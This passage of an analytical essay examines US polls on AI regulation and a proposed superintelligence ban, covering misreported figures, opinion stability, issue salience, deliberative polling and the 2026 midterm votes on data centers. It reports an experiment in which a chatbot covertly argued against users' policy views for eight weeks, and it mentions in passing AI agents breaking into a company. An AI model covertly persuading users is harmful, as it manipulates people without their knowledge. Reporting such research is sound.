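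The release also describes the 5% as supporters of "the current status quo of unregulated development". But Bryson Gillette's class for people who accepted development under current conditions contains 16%. The 5% is too low even as a measure of support for unregulated development. Low scorers were 15% of all adults, and 39% of them supported unrestricted development in the separate ratings. That is about 6% of all adults, before counting any supporters among everyone else. Nolan repeated all three figures, though she named FLI as the source of the poll and attributed the 95% to Tegmark.

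Organizations other than FLI have made similar slips. A chart title in the AI Policy Institute's report says that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but another chart in the same report gives 61% for government-led safety standards. Live Science's headline said readers believed it was too late to stop AI, but that view came from the comments, and 76% of those who voted in the poll wanted to stop or delay it. Annenberg's spring press release reports that 72% of independents wanted more regulation, while its later topline gives 61% for the same survey. The topline counts people who gave no party as independents, which may explain the gap.

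### What to look for in a published poll

A reader can check most of these problems if the pollster publishes enough information:

- The exact questions in order, with any definitions, arguments or warnings that came first. Where the pollster tested several versions, the topline should give the number of people who saw each one.
- The percentage for every answer, including "don't know", and an explanation of any total that combines several answers.
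- The population, the dates and the method of recruitment. "Online panel" is too vague. The Marquette Law School Poll's *Methodology Statement* (2026) names the panel, explains how SSRS recruited it, and gives separate sample sizes and margins for adults, registered voters and likely voters.
- The weighting variables and whether the margin of error allows for weighting. The AP-NORC Center (2026) lists its variables, which include age, education and past vote, and the sources of the population figures it weights to.
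- The checks for careless or automated answers, and how many people failed them.
- Who paid for the survey, who wrote the questions, and whether the sponsor has published all the results or only some of them.

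## What a majority in a poll says about policy and votes

A fairly worded poll of a good sample can still mislead if people cite it for more than it measured. Suppose such a poll finds 65% support for banning superintelligence. A campaigner might draw five separate conclusions: the public is cautious, it has made up its mind, it cares a great deal, it would accept the law needed to enforce a ban, and politicians who oppose a ban will lose votes.

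| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People lean towards caution | Majorities in the same direction from different pollsters, samples and wordings |
| They hold the view firmly | The same people giving the same answer months later, and after hearing the other side |
| They rank it above other issues | Questions that make people choose among issues |
| They back a particular law with its costs | A question that describes the law's provisions, penalties and drawbacks, next to realistic alternatives |
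| They would vote on it | Choices between candidates who differ on the issue, with party and other positions held fixed |

None of these follows automatically from the one above it. For example, someone can hold the same view of AI for decades without ever basing a vote on it.

The first claim has good support, including in places that decide elections. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that likely voters in ten toss-up House districts preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 8%. The size of the cautious majority varies by poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters in a September poll thought AI was moving too fast, while other pollsters that year found 57% to 71%.

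### How firm opinions about AI are

Reuters and Ipsos found in October 2026 that 62% of voters thought AI could endanger humankind, about the same as in August 2025. Between the two polls, AI agents broke into a company and leading executives called for a slowdown. Support for guardrails over no regulation also stayed steady during 2026. After the January poll of House districts, the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred guardrails by 81% to 6% in eight states with competitive Senate races in February, and by 78% to 8% among likely voters nationally in June.

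The total can stay the same even when many people change their answers. If 15% of voters switched from "yes" to "no" and another 15% switched the other way, the total would stay at 62%. Pollsters can detect this only by interviewing the same people more than once. When Annenberg did so in 2026, people's two answers about AI's overall effect matched only moderately well.

There is less evidence about a ban or a pause, and it is less reassuring. YouGov found 69%, 61% and 56% support for a six-month pause in three polls between April and June 2023, though the polls were not identical. Repeated questions about banning superintelligence are hard to find.

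Opinions about data centers show how quickly a view can change once an issue becomes concrete. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that the share of voters who opposed data centers in or near their community rose 21 points, from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026. Support fell by only 6 points, from 33% to 27%, so the other 15 points must have come, on balance, from people who had been neutral, a group that shrank from about 25% to 10%. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact also rose in AP-NORC polling, from 41% to 53% in a year.

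In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court had done it. Superintelligence is still abstract to most people, so opinion about banning it could also change quickly after a disaster or a medical breakthrough.

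Another test of how firmly people hold a view is whether they keep it when someone argues against it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved support for the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

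That policy had nothing to do with AI, and people may hold their views on superintelligence more or less firmly. Still, if one conversation can move an opinion by 21 points, a determined opposing campaign could overturn a majority of 64%. Opinions may change less in practice, because people can ignore a campaign or close a chat window, and the weaker, unannounced form of persuasion in the same experiment hardly affected participants. Even an opinion that is easy to change can last for years if few people hear a direct argument against it.

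### Opinion after discussion

A deliberative poll measures what people think after they have studied and discussed an issue. James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes a large American example from September 2019, when 523 people met in Dallas. They read balanced briefing materials that experts from both parties had vetted, discussed proposals in small moderated groups, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. They completed surveys before and after.

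Democrats' support for a government-funded bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21% after participants learned what it would cost. Republicans' support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. The two parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 most partisan proposals.

No deliberative poll on banning superintelligence appears to exist. The bond is a better guide to what one would find than the narrowing between parties, because Democrats and Republicans are already fairly close on this subject. The bond was an attractive idea with a drawback that many supporters had not considered, and support for a ban might fall in the same way once participants had discussed delayed medicines, data center inspections and what China would do. Support might also rise. In the 2025 FLI survey, people who knew more about current AI were more opposed to building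 superhuman AI, although the knowledge quiz partly measured concern as well.

Superintelligence would also be harder to deliberate about than a bond for every child. Experts can estimate the bond's price and mostly agree on it, but they disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, so participants might end up deciding which expert to trust. Even a perfect deliberative poll would describe what Americans could come to think after a weekend on the subject, and nearly all of them would vote without having spent one.

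### How AI ranks among voters' concerns

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. When the same respondents picked the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Yet 51% supported a pause on some AI research. Many of them were evidently supporting a pause on something they seldom thought about. (The poll did not ask how much people worried about other public issues, so 72% may be less unusual than it sounds.)

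Fear of AI seems to have grown since then, but its priority is still low. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. That leaves about 2% who did both, which allows a comparison:

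$$\frac{2\%}{27\%} \approx 7\% \text{ of those who expect extinction}, \qquad \frac{6\%-2\%}{100\%-27\%} \approx 5\% \text{ of everyone else}.$$

Rounding could move the first figure by several points, but people who believed that AI would probably wipe out humanity were apparently hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a top issue. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters see no effect on their own lives. Some may also expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Others may have said "likely" without meaning much by it.

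Two of the 2026 rankings are about AI data centers, which are easier to see than superintelligence. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3% of voters called them the country's most important issue in an NBC News poll in October, but a majority called them a crucial or major factor in exit polls a few weeks later. Part of the difference comes from the format, since a voter can name only one most important issue but can call several things a major factor. CBS News (2026) reports that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, so a bare majority for data centers looks less impressive.

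*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports a result from another format, in which people could choose as many issues as they liked.

| Source | What voters could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hartig | Any number of "very important" issues | Economy 84% |
| CBS News | Any number of "major" factors | Corruption and cost of living about 90% each |
| Jain | Two top issues | AI 6% |
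| Emerson College Polling | One top issue | Threats to democracy 28%, economy 27%, immigration 16%, healthcare 13% |
| Reason, on NBC News | One most important issue | AI data centers 3% |

The top four issues in Emerson's result add up to 84%, leaving 16% for AI and every other subject. Their shares also changed between June and July, when democracy rose by 10 points and the economy fell by 11. So a low rank for AI in one month is weak evidence about its rank a year later.

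Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, while intensity is how strongly they feel about it. Critics of AI clearly feel more strongly than its supporters. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57% of adults called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Among all adults, 17% chose "extremely bad" and 2% chose "extremely good". But people split 50% to 49% on whether AI was good or bad for them personally. A politician who restricts AI would have more passionate supporters than opponents, at least until a restriction took away something that people use.

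### Support for a goal and support for a law

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence came out in October 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety newsletter, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and others objected that it gave no details on how to implement a moratorium, and that doing so would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus is useful because it motivates people to work out the details.

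Ball's objection applies more strongly to polls than to public statements, because people who sign a statement have presumably thought about it, while a poll respondent may spend ten seconds on the question. The Sanders and Casar bill shows how much a short question can leave out. Landes (2026) explains in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill's pause would cover systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a threshold most respondents would not understand. HK01 (2026) reports in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI* that the government could dissolve a company that broke the law and seize its assets, and that employees who made no decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A person could want superintelligence prevented and still find some of these provisions excessive.

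Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of The Argument, made a similar point about universal basic income in the conversation with Jain. Voters said they would support it if AI caused mass unemployment, but she noted that it could mean $15,000 or $50,000 a person.

Alexander's reply also works for polls taken before a law is drafted. Legislators have little reason to draft a complicated law if nobody supports its goal, and majority support for the goal suggests that drafting may be worthwhile. Sanders and Casar announced their bill less than a year after the Statement, which fits this account, though they may have written it anyway. Once a draft exists, the earlier majority is no longer good evidence of support for it, because people who agree on the goal can disagree about the details. For example, making the ban permanent would divide the 64% in FLI's survey.

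Ball's point about difficulty is also harder to answer than his point about missing details. If nobody can find a way to detect secret development, for example, more agreement on the goal will not produce a workable law. A poll can't show whether a ban is enforceable, however the pollster words the question.

### The comparison with factory farming

Skeptics sometimes compare these polls with Sentience Institute surveys in which almost half of US adults supported a ban on factory farming. The institute also conducted the AIMS surveys. Most of the respondents presumably went on buying meat, eggs and milk, so their answers looked more like vague disapproval than support for a law. When other researchers tried to replicate the result, they found support close to 15%.

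If support for a superintelligence ban shrank in the same proportion, 64% would become about 20%. But one reason to expect a smaller drop is self-interest. A ban on factory farming would make most people's food more expensive or unavailable, and they would notice the next time they went shopping. A superintelligence ban would not take away anything people have now, so supporters would have less reason to abandon it when it became a serious proposal.

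The other reason is social pressure. Many people believe that factory farming is wrong, or that others think so, which makes it uncomfortable to defend. Favoring AI development carries less stigma. In 2023, Rethink Priorities looked for a related kind of pressure by asking people to guess how many Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. People who hide their own opinion may still reveal it in what they say about others. About 9% said they believed this themselves, while the average guess was 18% and the median 13%. If respondents had been exaggerating their fears to seem responsible, we would expect guesses below 9%. However, people may be bad at guessing, and the test was about a belief rather than support for a ban.

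The argument from self-interest is persuasive about current support but less so about future support. Someone who eats meat knows what she would lose under a ban, whereas the losses from a superintelligence ban would be cures and inventions that nobody can name yet. Supporters may be overlooking those losses rather than accepting them. Their support could fall if a company announced that its next system would probably cure a particular cancer.

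Support for an AI ban also may not last, even if people would give up little personally. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, support fell by two-thirds when voters could choose guardrails instead, even though they weren't reminded of a ban's downsides.

There is also some evidence that Americans don't support every ban a pollster mentions. Jain reports that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, with software engineering and manufacturing as the exceptions.

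### The midterms of November 2026

The midterms offer almost no direct evidence about superintelligence. The closest test was a set of local votes on data centers, most of which went against the data centers. Reason counts 41 local initiatives, most of them for bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and says the side opposed to data centers won all but two. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by a group of survey researchers, reports 40 wins out of 41. Landes cites a tracker with roughly 45 measures, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. The counts probably differ in what they include, but restrictions did well in all of them.

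Advocates of a superintelligence ban quickly claimed momentum. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who co-sponsored the House bill, called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban after her party's victory. Landes objects that a town voting against a data center is deciding about permits and costs, not taking a position on advanced AI. The survey behind the Talking Points Memo article mostly supports him. In August 2026, 65% of its 1,000 respondents opposed data centers in their communities. When asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

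Opinions about AI and about data centers are partly related. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data center nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Distrust of AI may make people less willing to put up with the noise and the bills, even if those are the only complaints they mention.

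It is also unclear how much data centers affected votes for candidates. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes an exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. In the August survey, opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

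But people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted the party's position on data centers, and statistical controls can't fully rule this out. Reason reports that Democrats who ran ads about data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set candidates apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message. Trump's approval was 38% in the early exit polls and most voters were unhappy about prices, so Democrats had plenty of other reasons to win.

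A superintelligence ban would face the same difficulty in winning votes, with an issue that is further from daily life. Let $S$ and $O$ be the shares of voters who support and oppose a ban, and let $t_S$ and $t_O$ be the shares of each group who would change their vote because of it. A candidate who backs the ban against a rival who opposes it gains

$$S\,t_S - O\,t_O.$$

Data for Progress found 68% support and 25% opposition for the Sanders and Casar package. If 2% of supporters and 6% of opponents would change their vote over it (both figures are invented), a candidate who backs the package would gain 1.4 points and lose 1.5, a net loss despite majority support. Judging by the intensity figures, supporters of restrictions may feel more strongly, which would help the candidate, but people can feel strongly about AI and still vote for their usual party. For the same reason, the 58% opposition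 to companies building superintelligent AI that Mousicos reported the week before the election does not show how many of those people voted differently.

A pollster could estimate $t_S$ and $t_O$ by asking voters to choose between two invented candidates whose parties, positions on the ban and positions on the cost of living are varied at random. The pollster could then measure how much a candidate's position on the ban affects voters' choices when the candidates also differ in other ways.

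Public opinion can influence politics without changing many votes, because politicians and donors try to anticipate it. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found the two largest networks of AI political committees spent $50.7 million in the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. According to The Intercept, they held back once they saw how the public felt about AI. Another possibility is that money buys more influence in primaries, where fewer people vote.

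### Whether a majority should decide

Even an informed, stable and intense majority for a ban would leave open whether public opinion ought to settle a question about technical risk. Part of the disagreement comes from treating it as a single question. Suppose that superintelligence would bring benefits worth $B$ if it went well and losses worth $L$ if it went badly, and that the probability of the bad outcome is $p$. Building it is worth the risk only if

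$$(1-p)B > pL, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

Estimating the risk $p$ is a technical problem, and polls are a poor way to solve it. About a quarter of respondents in the 2023 AIMS survey thought superintelligence already existed. How much $B$ matters compared with $L$ is a value judgment, on which engineers have no special authority. Someone who considers the loss 99 times as important as the benefit should accept a risk of at most 1%.

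The best argument for giving the public a say is that everyone would be exposed to the danger, including people who never use AI, while the companies that understand the systems best also profit from building them. Experts disagree widely about $p$, the probability of disaster, so somebody has to decide how cautious to be in the meantime, and that decision is a value judgement. The Statement on Superintelligence makes a similar division, with scientists judging safety and the public giving or withholding consent.

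Part of the case against majority rule is that the public's answer depends so much on the question. A law can hardly follow the majority if the majority changes with the alternatives offered. Elected representatives can compare several policies, hear evidence in private and trade one aim against another, none of which a respondent can do in a survey.

A majority of Americans also can't consent on behalf of everyone affected. Supporters of a ban often use this argument against the companies, since people in other countries would share the risk without having agreed to it. But the argument also applies to a ban, because if superintelligence could cure diseases, a majority of mostly healthy adults would be deciding how long patients around the world should wait for those cures.
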